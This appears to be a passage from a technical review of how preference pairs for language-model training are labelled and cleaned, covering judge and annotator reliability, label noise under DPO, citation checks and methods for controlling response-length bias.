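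Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real opinion about the content, as with the greeting, and another 14 to judgements formed on the spot. One annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it looked balanced one time and evasive the other. The researchers inferred these explanations from the content and did not ask the annotators.

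A score from 0 to 100 also has no fixed meaning, so the same person may use the scale differently from day to day. Choosing between two responses avoids that problem, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such choices are probably stable when the difference in quality is clear. Their findings give the most reason to doubt labels for closely matched responses and for contested values.

### Language-model judges and reward models

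Language-model judges are cheaper than people and can apply the same long instructions to every pair. Their best-known error is position bias, where the verdict depends on which response comes first. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found position bias of between 25% and 75% in GPT-4 and Claude models. Their own annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. This imbalance is much smaller, and it could also have arisen if stronger models wrote more of the second responses.

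Judges also tend to prefer long answers, and they do worse when both responses are good. On RewardBench in 2024, GPT-4o picked the response labelled better in 86.7% of all tasks, but in only 76.1% of the Chat-Hard tasks, which pair a good answer with a great one. Newer judges are much stronger, so these figures matter mainly for datasets judged by models of that generation.

A reward model scores each response separately, so it has no position bias. It also gives the same response the same score every time, so scoring a response twice adds no information. Any error it learned from its training pairs will recur throughout the new dataset. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward models trained on UltraFeedback or Anthropic's dialogues scored below 55% on Chat-Hard, where guessing gives 50%. Their own best reward model, with 70 billion parameters, scored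 85.7% on that category and 94.1% overall. The models differ too much in size and age for the training data to explain the whole difference.

### Known model strength and direct checks

A builder can also label a pair without reading it by assuming that the stronger model wrote the better response. In the study by Geng and colleagues, always choosing the larger model's answer matched GPT-4o's choice 80.5% of the time. This rule is wrong when the weaker model happens to do better on a prompt, and when the property being judged is one on which the larger model is worse, such as resistance to jailbreaks.

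Direct checks replace opinion with a test, a proof or a source. Each can fail in its own way:

- A program can pass every test and still crash on an input that nobody tested.
- A proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof of the wrong statement.
- A source can be out of date, or can discuss the topic without supporting the claim.

Repeating a check almost always gives the same verdict, so near-perfect agreement between runs is little evidence that the check is accurate. The builder has to inspect a sample by hand to see whether the check measures the intended property.

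Where a good check exists, though, it can teach a model something that general preferences do not. Xue, Liu and Hu (2026), in *ZOOWORK-SHOPRANKER*, trained models to rank products for shopping searches. When a search stated a budget, a program could label the pairs by comparing prices with the limit. In some test pairs, the budget was above both prices and the more expensive product was the right choice, so a model could not succeed by always picking the cheaper one. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on the program's labels got 94.7% of the budget pairs right, more than any other model tested, including an 8-billion-parameter one trained on judges' preferences. The researchers did not test whether the approach works for other constraints.

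### How a pair earns its label

When no direct check is available, a builder can ask several judges and keep only the pairs on which they agree. This helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each label 80% of pairs correctly. The table compares the case where their errors are independent with one where half of each judge's errors fall on the same pairs.

| Rule | Pairs kept, independent errors | Labels correct | Pairs kept, half of errors shared | Labels correct |
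|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 100% | 90% | 100% | 87% |
| All three agree | 52% | 98% | 73% | 86% |

Requiring all three judges to agree removes nearly all of the wrong labels if their errors are independent. But if half of the errors are shared, unanimity is no more accurate than a majority vote, because the judges all agree on the wrong label when they share an error. Three copies of one model are therefore a poor panel. Models from different developers are better, though they probably still share some errors if they were trained on similar text.

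Xue and colleagues used models from three families as judges to label the benchmark on which they tested their shopping models. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and its vote counted only if it picked the same product both times. They kept a pair if at least one judge chose consistently and no other judge contradicted it.

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| All three judges chose the same product | 1,843 |
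| Two chose the same product, one had no consistent preference | 4,445 |
| One chose a product, two had no consistent preference | 4,223 |
| Judges chose different products | 139 |
| No judge had a consistent preference | 12,350 |

When at least two judges had a consistent preference, they agreed in about 98% of pairs (6,288 of 6,427). That is impressive for products that the shop's search engine had ranked next to each other. However, these pairs make up only 28% of the 23,000, and the figure measures agreement between models rather than with shoppers.

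The evidence is much weaker for the 4,223 pairs with one vote. Google's Gemma had a consistent preference in 92.7% of the pairs that the researchers kept, compared with 18.6% for Alibaba's Qwen, so many of the one-vote labels probably come from Gemma alone. Every ranking model scored 20 to 26 points lower on one-vote pairs than on those with three votes, either because the pairs are harder or because more of the labels are wrong.

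For training, Xue and colleagues were stricter and required Gemma and Qwen to agree in both orders. They kept the third model family out of training so that the benchmark would not depend entirely on the judges used to train the models.

Requiring strict agreement among judges makes it harder to collect hard negatives. After initial training, the researchers looked for pairs that their model scored almost equally, since the model should learn the most from those. The share of pairs with clear agreement among the judges fell from 26% to 6% over successive rounds. Most of the remaining pairs contained two good products or two bad ones, and the judges couldn't tell which was better either.

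### Recording how strong a preference is

A strength label could help a builder decide how much to trust a pair. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested this in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, using HelpSteer3, a successor to Nvidia's earlier dataset. They held out one annotator's vote and looked at pairs on which all the other annotators preferred the same response. The held-out annotator agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when their preferences were weak, and 100% of the time when they were moderate or strong.

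Perfect agreement across almost 4,000 votes is suspicious, and the earlier dataset's filter probably explains it. That filter removed pairs whose three most similar labels spanned more than 2 points on a scale from −3 to 3. If two annotators rate a preference at 2 and the third prefers the other response, even slightly, the labels span at least 3 points and the filter removes the pair. A pair with this kind of disagreement can stay in the dataset only if the other two annotators both gave the weakest rating. If HelpSteer3 went through the same filter, the 100% figures result from the filter and don't show how reliable strong preferences are.

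The training loss can also take preference strength into account. Khorasani and colleagues modified DPO to require a larger implicit reward margin for stronger preferences. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this version won 54.8% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on 800 prompts (95% confidence interval 51.4% to 58.2%). With a 1-billion-parameter model, it won 50.6%, which is no clear improvement. Their full method won 65.3% and 61.5% respectively, but it also adjusts for response length and differences between prompts. A reward model judged all of these comparisons.

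Wang and colleagues weighted pairs by their strength labels, so that a "much better" pair counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. This raised their reward model's RewardBench score from 91.5% to 92.7%, while using the labels to require larger margins left it at 91.5%.

All of these methods share a difficulty: two people can agree on which response is better and still disagree about how much better it is. Chittepu and colleagues propose asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger, which needs no numerical scale. In their main experiments, they derived the answers from UltraFeedback scores, so they tested whether a model can learn from such comparisons but not whether people can make them reliably.

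### Keeping only reliable differences

When a judge's scores vary from one run to the next, the result of a single comparison can be luck. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured each candidate five times. The candidates were ways of rewriting a web page so that AI search tools would cite it more. The chosen candidate was the one with the highest average, provided it beat the unaltered page in a statistical test (Welch's t-test, with about a 5% chance of a false positive). The rejected candidate was a hard negative, the one most similar to the chosen candidate among those that were significantly worse.

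The test is less strict than it appears because it was applied to up to 50 candidates for each page. If none of the 50 had a real effect, two or three would still be expected to pass by chance, and the candidate with the highest average would probably be one of them. Measuring the winner again with fresh runs would remove most of this problem. But repeated measurement can't correct a consistent bias. A judge that gives higher scores to a confident tone will do so in all five runs, and the difference will look highly reliable.

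### What wrong labels do to training

Suppose 90% of careful judges would prefer response A to response B, and 20% of the labels in the dataset are then flipped at random. A wins whenever a judge preferred it and the label survived, or a judge preferred B and the label was flipped:

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

The preference now appears as 74%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between A and B shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. Clear preferences lose the most:

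| True preference | Preference after 20% flips | True reward difference | Apparent reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Random flips shrink every difference but reverse none of them, as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels. With unlimited data, a model could still learn which response is better, but real datasets are far from unlimited. In the HelpSteer3 training data that Khorasani and colleagues used, 22,112 of 22,756 prompts have only one pair of responses, so no other pair on the same prompt can offset a wrong label.

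DPO also gives wrong labels extra weight. Suppose the model has learned a preference well enough to give it an implicit reward margin of 2. A correctly labelled pair then has a gradient weight of 0.12, while a flipped one has a weight of 0.88. If 20% of such pairs are flipped, their total weight exceeds that of the correct 80%, and training starts to undo what the model has learned.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested how wrong labels affect training by flipping 10% to 30% of the labels before fine-tuning a language model. With standard DPO, the model's quality fell steadily as the share of flipped labels rose. In *CompassDPO* (2026), which used safety data and flip rates from 0% to 30%, every method tested also got worse as the rate rose, and standard DPO was highly sensitive to the flips.

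If the builder knows the flip rate $\epsilon$, it is possible to correct the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method for this called robust DPO. Let $\ell$ be a pair's ordinary DPO loss and $\ell'$ its loss with the labels swapped. The corrected loss is then

$$\ell + \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\,(\ell - \ell').$$

The correction subtracts a share of the loss with the labels swapped. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, each pair contributes 1.33 times its ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the swapped loss. Averaged over random flips, the errors cancel, leaving the ordinary DPO loss on the true labels. In the *CompassDPO* experiments, performance declined more slowly with this correction but still dropped noticeably at higher flip rates.

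Another approach is to identify individual wrong labels. Luo and colleagues give each label a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the label, 0.5 ignores it, and 0 reverses it. The weight falls when the partly trained model's predictions strongly contradict the label. Their method's win rate did not decline as they flipped more labels, and it was higher than that of ordinary DPO on the original labels, perhaps because those labels already contained some errors.

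Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well flips can be identified from a single label per pair. In the example with a 90% preference and 20% flips, 26% of labels favour B. About 69% of those are flips (0.18 out of 0.26) and the rest are honest minority judgements, but even someone who knew the true reward difference could not tell which were which. They show that identifying every flip in a dataset of $n$ pairs requires reward differences of about $\log n$. For 60,000 pairs, that is a difference of 11, or near-total certainty about every pair. Asking a second judge is usually a better way to resolve a doubtful label.

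Hard negatives add another risk, because a model that has not yet learned to detect a subtle error may confidently prefer the response that contains it. A method that favors the model's preference over the label could then reverse the labels that would have trained the model to detect such errors.

Real errors are also rarely random. Suppose confidence is unrelated to quality, so the better response sounds more confident in half of the pairs. If a judge mislabels 20% of all pairs, always because the worse response sounds more confident, the confident response wins 70% of the time. With random flips, it would win 50%. Systematic errors create a spurious preference that a correction based on one overall flip rate does not remove. To address this, *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from its features, which works only if those features capture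 what misled the judge.

### Support inside the response

Ordinary preference labels are only weak evidence of which response is better supported. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify the written reasons that annotators gave for their choices. The model classified 63.7% as discussing how informative the responses were, 16.0% as discussing truthfulness, and 13.3% as discussing which response was better supported. Annotators were told to search the internet when they were unsure of a fact, but preferring the more informative answer can still reward details that nobody checked.

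Builders can get a stronger signal by checking each claim. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt, split them into individual claims, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The response with the larger share of correct claims became the chosen one. They also tried a version that used no sources and scored each claim by a language model's confidence in it. After DPO, their 7-billion-parameter model made 58% fewer factual errors than Llama-2-chat in biographies and 40% fewer in answers to medical questions, measured as a share of claims. The share of correct claims can also rise when a model leaves out claims it has low confidence in, even if it gives no more correct ones. This may be what the builder wants for biographies.

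Preference pairs that teach citation need a check beyond factual accuracy, because a response can link a true claim to an irrelevant page. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests citations by changing the source material. If a passage supports a statement, deleting the passage should make the model much less likely to produce the statement, and keeping only that passage should leave the statement about as likely as before. The method uses this test to score and rank alternative citations for the same statement, then builds preference pairs from the ranking. Training on these pairs raised a combined measure of citation precision and coverage by up to 5.3 points on a benchmark of long documents.

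A model can't do well on those alternatives just by adding references, because they are attached to the same statement, but it could on many natural pairs. If most chosen responses have citations and most rejected ones don't, the model can learn a spurious preference for citations and might learn to invent plausible references.

Experiments by Sourirajan and colleagues suggest that language models respond to the appearance of evidence. The researchers measured how prominently AI-generated answers cited a web page before and after a language model rewrote it. Among five competing pages, an unaltered page scored about 20 on this measure.

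| Rewrite | Score with gpt-oss-120b | Score with Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| Add citations | 21.7 | 21.4 |
| Add quotations | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Add statistics | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| Make it concise | 23.4 | 21.1 |

All three ways of adding evidence raised the score, which doesn't measure whether the added material is true. The effects are small, and concise writing helped as much as statistics with one of the models. The experiment tested which pages a model cites, so it is only indirect evidence about how a model would judge two answers. Still, a judge with the same tendency would reward responses for containing quotations and figures, and its labels would pass on that preference.

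A builder can guard against this by giving both responses the same number of citations in the same format, but having the rejected response cite passages that are on topic and don't support its claims. For the question about medieval Europe, both responses could cite an astronomy textbook of the period, but only the chosen one would cite the chapter that describes the Earth as a sphere. The builder can then test what the model learned by giving it new questions with sources that contradict the expected answer or don't address it. A model that learned to use evidence should change its answer or say that the sources don't settle the question, while one that learned only to add citations will probably cite them for the expected answer anyway.

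## Controlling for response length

Extra length sometimes makes a response better. If a prompt asks for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and one response gives a complete proof in 150 words while the other skips a step and takes 90, the extra 60 words are part of what makes the first response better. In other pairs, the difference in length is incidental to quality. If a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and one response adds a paragraph on the history of Canberra, the extra words don't help a user who only wanted the name.

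One way to tell the two cases apart is to shorten the longer response and see whether it loses anything the user needs. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models in this way with maths questions, because a correct answer can be cut to a minimum or padded to hundreds of words and still be correct. The paper allows a reward model to take some account of length, as long as extra words don't make it prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

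### Three sources of length bias

The judge is one source of length bias. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 comparison in which models' win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in their answers. Stronger models may also write more varied text, so bias may not explain all of the correlation.

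Findings on length bias in newer judges are mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) audited 21 language-model judges and measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all of them, about a tenth of the effects reported for judges from 2023, though it used only one set of instructions and one measure of length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judges still favoured longer answers, though Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. Some judges preferred length regardless of content, while Claude and GPT-4o penalised filler but still rewarded more complete answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that some judges that read both images and text strongly preferred a wordier version of the same answer. Builders therefore need to test their chosen judge for length bias on their own task.

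The dataset is another source of length bias. Park and colleagues found that chosen responses are about 5% longer than rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogues and about 8% longer in a standard set of Reddit summaries. This difference may come from biased labels or from longer answers being better. Either way, DPO can amplify it, just as it amplified a difference of one bold heading. When Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on these datasets, its answers were on average twice as long as those in the data.

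The third source is the DPO loss, which sums log-ratios over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 400-token response gains 4 and a 100-token response gains 1. When the long response is chosen and $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward margin grows by 0.3, although the model has learned nothing about why that response was better. When the short response is chosen, lowering the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.01 increases the margin by the same amount.

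Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, tested whether it matters if the chosen response is the longer or the shorter one. They trained Tülu-2-13B with DPO on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. The model's average on five benchmarks was 49.7 before training, 51.0 after training on the long-chosen pairs, and 40.6 after training on the short-chosen pairs. With the short-chosen pairs, its IFEval score fell from 37.2 to 6.0. A general fall in token probabilities could explain the drop, but the two sets also differ in content, since short responses are preferred for different reasons than long ones.

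Checking a trained model against its training pairs can miss length bias. Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on those pairs, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers the trained model wrote itself.

### Two corrections from 2024

Park and colleagues added a length penalty to the RLHF goal, so that each token costs $\alpha$, and then repeated the derivation of DPO. The result is a loss with one new term:

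$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big].$$

Here $m$ is the ordinary implicit reward margin and $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. If the chosen response is longer, the new term accounts for part of the judge's preference, so the model needs a smaller margin to reach the same loss. If it is shorter, the model needs a larger one. Later papers call this method R-DPO.

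Lu and colleagues changed the margin itself. Their method, SamPO, counts the same number of tokens from both responses:

$$m_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta \sum_{t \in S_w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t)} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t \in S_l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t)}.$$

Each term is the probability of token $t$ given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the shorter response has 100 tokens, $S_w$ and $S_l$ each contain 100 tokens. The set for the shorter response includes all of its tokens, and the set for the longer response is a random sample of its tokens.

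A simpler alternative, length-normalised DPO, divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

$$m_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The table shows how each loss affects the gradient for the pair with 400 and 100 tokens, after every token has gained 0.01. The total push on a response is $\beta$ times the pair's weight times the number of tokens counted. For the normalised loss, it is $\beta$ times the weight, because the division cancels the number of tokens. The table uses $\beta = 5$ for the normalised loss and $\beta = 0.1$ for the others.

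| Loss | Weight, long response chosen | Push up / push down | Weight, short response chosen | Push up / push down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.426 | 17.0 / 4.3 | 0.574 | 5.7 / 23.0 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 0.036 | 1.4 / 0.4 | 0.964 | 9.6 / 38.6 |
| SamPO | 0.500 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 0.500 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 0.500 | 2.5 / 2.5 | 0.500 | 2.5 / 2.5 |

R-DPO changes only the pair's weight. It makes the pair count about a twelfth as much when the long response is chosen, but the long response still gets four times the push of the short one. SamPO and length normalisation make the two pushes equal. The table also shows that DPO partly offsets the effect of a long response's extra tokens, because a larger margin lowers a pair's weight. This qualifies Lu and colleagues' explanation for verbosity, which is that pairs with a long chosen response dominate training because DPO overestimates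 their reward.

The right value of $\alpha$ depends on the data. Park and colleagues used 0.01 for Anthropic's dialogues, where the average difference in length is about 4 units, so the term adds about 0.04 to an average pair. With the same $\alpha$, the term adds 3 to the pair in the table, which almost removes that pair from training.

In tests with suitable settings, R-DPO's length penalty shortened answers without a statistically significant change in win rate at the same $\beta$. When a run with the penalty and a run with a larger $\beta$ produced answers of the same average length, GPT-4 preferred the answers from the run with the penalty, with win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

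On dialogue, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the model's answers within the first tenth of a pass over the data, and its win rate peaked there. R-DPO improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that the ordinary DPO model first learned to write more, which was easy to learn, and then failed to pick up subtler improvements.

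Lu and colleagues compared these methods and SimPO on UltraFeedback. Raheja and Pochhi describe SimPO as using length-normalised log-probabilities and a fixed target margin, without a reference model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and average answer lengths.

| Training | Tülu-2-13B, win rate | Tokens | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 262 | 22.9 | 421 |
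| DPO | 15.0 | 372 | 23.2 | 422 |
| R-DPO | 13.4 | 250 | 27.4 | 377 |
| SimPO | 7.8 | 336 | 31.3 | 375 |
| SamPO | 17.6 | 339 | 32.0 | 375 |

SamPO had the highest win rate with both models, while R-DPO raised the win rate of one and lowered that of the other. DPO does not always lengthen answers, since it did not do so for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through extensive preference training. SamPO also reversed the collapse on pairs whose chosen response was the shorter one, raising the benchmark average from 40.6 to 49.7. That only matches the model's score before training, so training on these pairs helped little even with the correction.

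### What later tests of these losses found

Neither correction has proved reliable on new data. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested both on MultiPref, a human-labelled dataset, with models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the extra length that DPO caused, but left the models biased toward the shorter response. SamPO produced longer answers than DPO at both sizes, as it had in one of Lu and colleagues' own experiments, where its summaries of Reddit posts averaged 70 tokens and DPO's averaged 54.

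Penalizing length may have little effect when training alternates between sampling new pairs and learning from them. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that, in this setting, R-DPO shortened answers by about 6%, and subtracting a length penalty from the reward when labelling pairs shortened them by about 1%.

Length normalisation has become common, but it also weakens the restraint that keeps the model near its reference. Dividing by 400 tokens has the same effect on a response as making $\beta$ 400 times smaller. Developers compensate with a larger $\beta$. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses $\beta = 5$, as do most of the runs in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets. That amounts to 0.05 per token for a 100-token response, which is within the usual range for DPO, and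 0.0125 per token for a 400-token response.

The benefits of length normalisation are also uneven. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) credits length-normalised DPO with shorter answers and more stable training. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that adding normalisation to its method significantly lowered scores on Arena-Hard and on MT-Bench, a test of conversations with follow-up questions. According to the paper, normalisation changes the effective $\beta$, so the lower scores may reflect an untuned $\beta$.

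### Fitting the bias in a reward model

All of these losses treat the labels as given. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) addresses length bias in the reward model that assigns the labels. Earlier methods usually assume that this length bias is linear, with each extra token adding the same amount to the score. Zhao and colleagues use a small neural network to learn how the bias varies with length.

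They first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. The small network then sees only the length of each response and learns to produce a prediction $\hat r$ that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward $r$. Next, they train the reward model further on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{debiased}} = \mathcal{L}_R + |\rho(r, \hat r)|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the usual reward-model loss and $\rho$ is the correlation between the reward and the prediction from length. The reward model must still rank chosen responses above rejected ones, but it pays for any score that length alone could predict. The two models take turns, training for eight steps each, so the small network keeps tracking whatever bias remains.

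The fitted curve was steep and nearly straight up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that it flattened, and in some cases sloped slightly downward. A linear penalty fits such a curve poorly. If the bonus for length stops growing at 100 tokens, answers of 150 and 600 tokens get the same bonus, but a linear penalty still penalizes the second answer for its extra 450 tokens. The bend at 100 tokens may be specific to this dataset, which consists mostly of short replies from Anthropic's dialogues.

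The next table shows how often each reward model agreed with the human label on held-out pairs.

| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen response longer | Rejected response longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, debiased | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ordinary | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, debiased | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

The ordinary Gemma model did worse than chance when the better response was shorter. Overall accuracy hides this because the chosen response was longer in 58% of pairs. A builder who reports only overall accuracy could reject the debiased Qwen model for scoring 0.3 points lower.

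Zhao and colleagues then used the reward models to relabel 8,000 pairs and trained on them with ordinary DPO. The responses and the loss stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of the labels. The debiased labels shortened answers by about 30%. With Qwen, the average answer fell from 254 tokens to 174, and the length-controlled win rate over the starting model rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. With Gemma, the average answer fell from 267 tokens to 189, and the win rate rose from 57.4% to 59.5%. Scores on MT-Bench and IFEval also rose slightly with both models.

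### Controlling length in the pairs

A builder can also control length by choosing or editing pairs, which works with any loss.

| Control | What it removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Match the lengths | The length difference within each pair | Few natural pairs match |
| Cap the ratio of lengths | Large relative differences | It drops good pairs and leaves a consistent small lean |
| Balance the direction across the dataset | The average advantage of longer responses | Length may still go with the size of the quality gap |
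| Rewrite one response | The difference in a chosen pair | The rewrite adds errors or its own style |
| Prefer the shorter of two equals | Part of a lean toward length | The model may learn that shorter is always better |

Chosen and rejected responses are easiest to match in length when they only need to differ by a few words. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained a model to call the right software tool, using pairs in which the rejected response kept the chosen one's arguments but had a randomly substituted tool name. Both responses therefore had about 7.5 words. The dataset also has 447 pairs about style, which differ in length, so the paper used a length-normalised loss to stop the model from fitting those pairs by length alone.

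A cap accepts approximate matches. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe a family of Japanese models trained on about 150,000 preference pairs each. For every prompt, they sampled four responses, had a language model score them, and paired the best with the worst. They discarded a pair if one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. These invented pairs show what such a cap does:

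| Chosen response | Rejected response | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proof, 420 tokens | Proof that omits a case, 240 | 1.75 | Dropped, though the extra length is needed |
| Direct answer, 20 | Same answer with padding, 120 | 6.0 | Dropped, though it would teach brevity |
| "Canberra", 4 | "It is Sydney", 7 | 1.75 | Dropped, though length hardly matters |
| Padded answer, 280 | Concise and equally good, 200 | 1.4 | Kept, though it rewards padding |
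| Long report, 3,000 | Weaker report, 2,000 | 1.5 | Kept, with a difference of 1,000 tokens |

The last row is a problem because the DPO loss depends on the difference in token counts, not their ratio. A shift of 0.01 per token adds 10 to the gap between the two reports' log-ratios, but only 0.03 to the gap for the two city names. A cap on the absolute difference would suit the loss better. Liu and colleagues also applied their cap only to final answers, although their models write out reasoning first and their DPO loss sums over the entire response. A pair with answers of similar length can therefore pass the filter even if the reasoning differs greatly in length.

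A cap on the length ratio can also discard a lot of data. If the lengths of a model's answers to a prompt are log-normally distributed, and about two thirds of them are between 0.67 and 1.5 times the typical length, a cap of 1.5 drops almost half of randomly matched pairs. Liu and colleagues don't compare training with and without the cap, so we can't tell from their results whether its benefit justified the lost data.

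Balancing how often the chosen and rejected responses are longer keeps more pairs. In a dataset like Zhao and colleagues', where the chosen response is longer in 58% of pairs and the rejected one in 42%, builders could equalise the two groups by dropping 16 of the 58 pairs in every 100 where the chosen response is longer, or by giving each of those 58 a weight of 0.72. The sizes of the differences also need balancing. If chosen responses are 300 tokens longer in half of the pairs and 50 tokens shorter in the rest, they are still longer on average. As Moya and colleagues' example showed, builders should also balance length separately within close pairs and within clear pairs.

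Developers can control for length while building pairs by making the correct response longer in some and shorter in others. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs long correct reasoning with short wrong reasoning, and short correct reasoning with long wrong reasoning. When no model can produce correct reasoning for a problem, it pairs the correct answer, without reasoning, with a long, persuasive wrong response. A judge trained on these pairs learns to look for correctness because length doesn't reliably indicate which response is right.

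Reweighting existing pairs by length alone is a cruder method. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gave less weight to pairs whose chosen response was longer and more weight to pairs whose rejected response was longer, then retrained a reward model on 74,508 pairs. Accuracy rose on the hard cases of a reward-model test but fell on the easy cases and on preferences from other datasets. The experiment was a baseline for the paper's own method and was not tuned for the best result.

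A builder can keep a useful pair by rewriting it to remove the padding, but then needs to check the rewritten response for correctness again. Rewriting both responses, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did in their tests of incidental features, avoids leaving a recognisable style on only one side.

A dataset builder can use tied pairs by marking the shorter response as chosen. Wang and colleagues instead dropped pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. If the longer response is chosen in 58% of 1,000 pairs, adding 160 tied pairs marked this way would make the two directions equal. A tied score isn't enough evidence that two responses are equally good, since the longer one may contain a condition or warning that the judge overlooked. Adding many more of these pairs could make the model's answers too short, because length is the only consistent difference within them.

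### How AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length

Length control also affects how researchers measure success. For each model, AlpacaEval 2 fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the model's answer and the baseline answer, as *RainbowPO* (2024) explains. In simplified form, the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to instruction $x$ is

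$$\sigma(a + c_x + b\,\ell_x),$$

where $a$ represents the model, $c_x$ the instruction, $\ell_x$ the length difference and $b$ the effect of length on the judge. The length-controlled win rate is the average of this probability with $\ell_x$ set to zero.

Suppose that $a + c_x$ is −0.6 and the length term is +0.6 because the model writes long answers. The judge then prefers the model's answers half the time, but the length-controlled rate is 35%. The correction can also raise a score. Before preference training, Tülu-2-13B had a raw win rate of 5.1% and a length-controlled rate of 10.0%, presumably because its answers were shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's.

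The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, so the adjusted scores match the preferences of Arena's users more closely. But the regression accounts only for length, so if a model's longer answers win because they cover more of the question, $b$ includes some of that advantage and the correction removes it.

Scores that aren't corrected for length are hard to interpret. In *BA-DPO*, a judge scored the 8-billion-parameter models and ranked the methods in order of answer length. The paper's own method scored 6.1 against 6.5 for DPO, and the paper concedes that it cannot separate this difference from the effect of shorter answers.

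### Does length control remove thoroughness?

People often value detail, which takes more words, and users sometimes ask for long answers outright. The right correlation between length and reward may therefore be positive. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their method, which pushes the correlation toward zero. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) raises the same problem for a method that corrects reward scores after training, because the method assumes that the true reward is independent of length. The paper adds that fixing one bias can redirect training toward another. For example, a model that is no longer rewarded for length may use more lists or a more confident tone.

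SimPO can make answers too short. In Lu and colleagues' experiments on Anthropic's dialogues, its answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. Where the preferred answer in the data was "I'll give you the links.", SimPO's was "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time, so a good win rate does not guarantee that answers are complete. On Reddit summaries, where omissions are easier to notice, SimPO won only 33% of the time. SimPO also drops the reference model, so length normalisation may not be the only cause of the short answers.

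A method can remove the reward for length without removing the reward for content. If a fuller answer is better because it covers an extra case, a judge can still prefer it for that reason. *Judging the Judges* shows that Claude and GPT-4o can make this distinction, at least on pairs built by adding filler to an answer or cutting content from it. Zhao and colleagues cite a method by Bu and colleagues (2025) that analyses the prompt and adjusts the length correction to suit it, so a request for an essay and a question about a date need not get the same correction.

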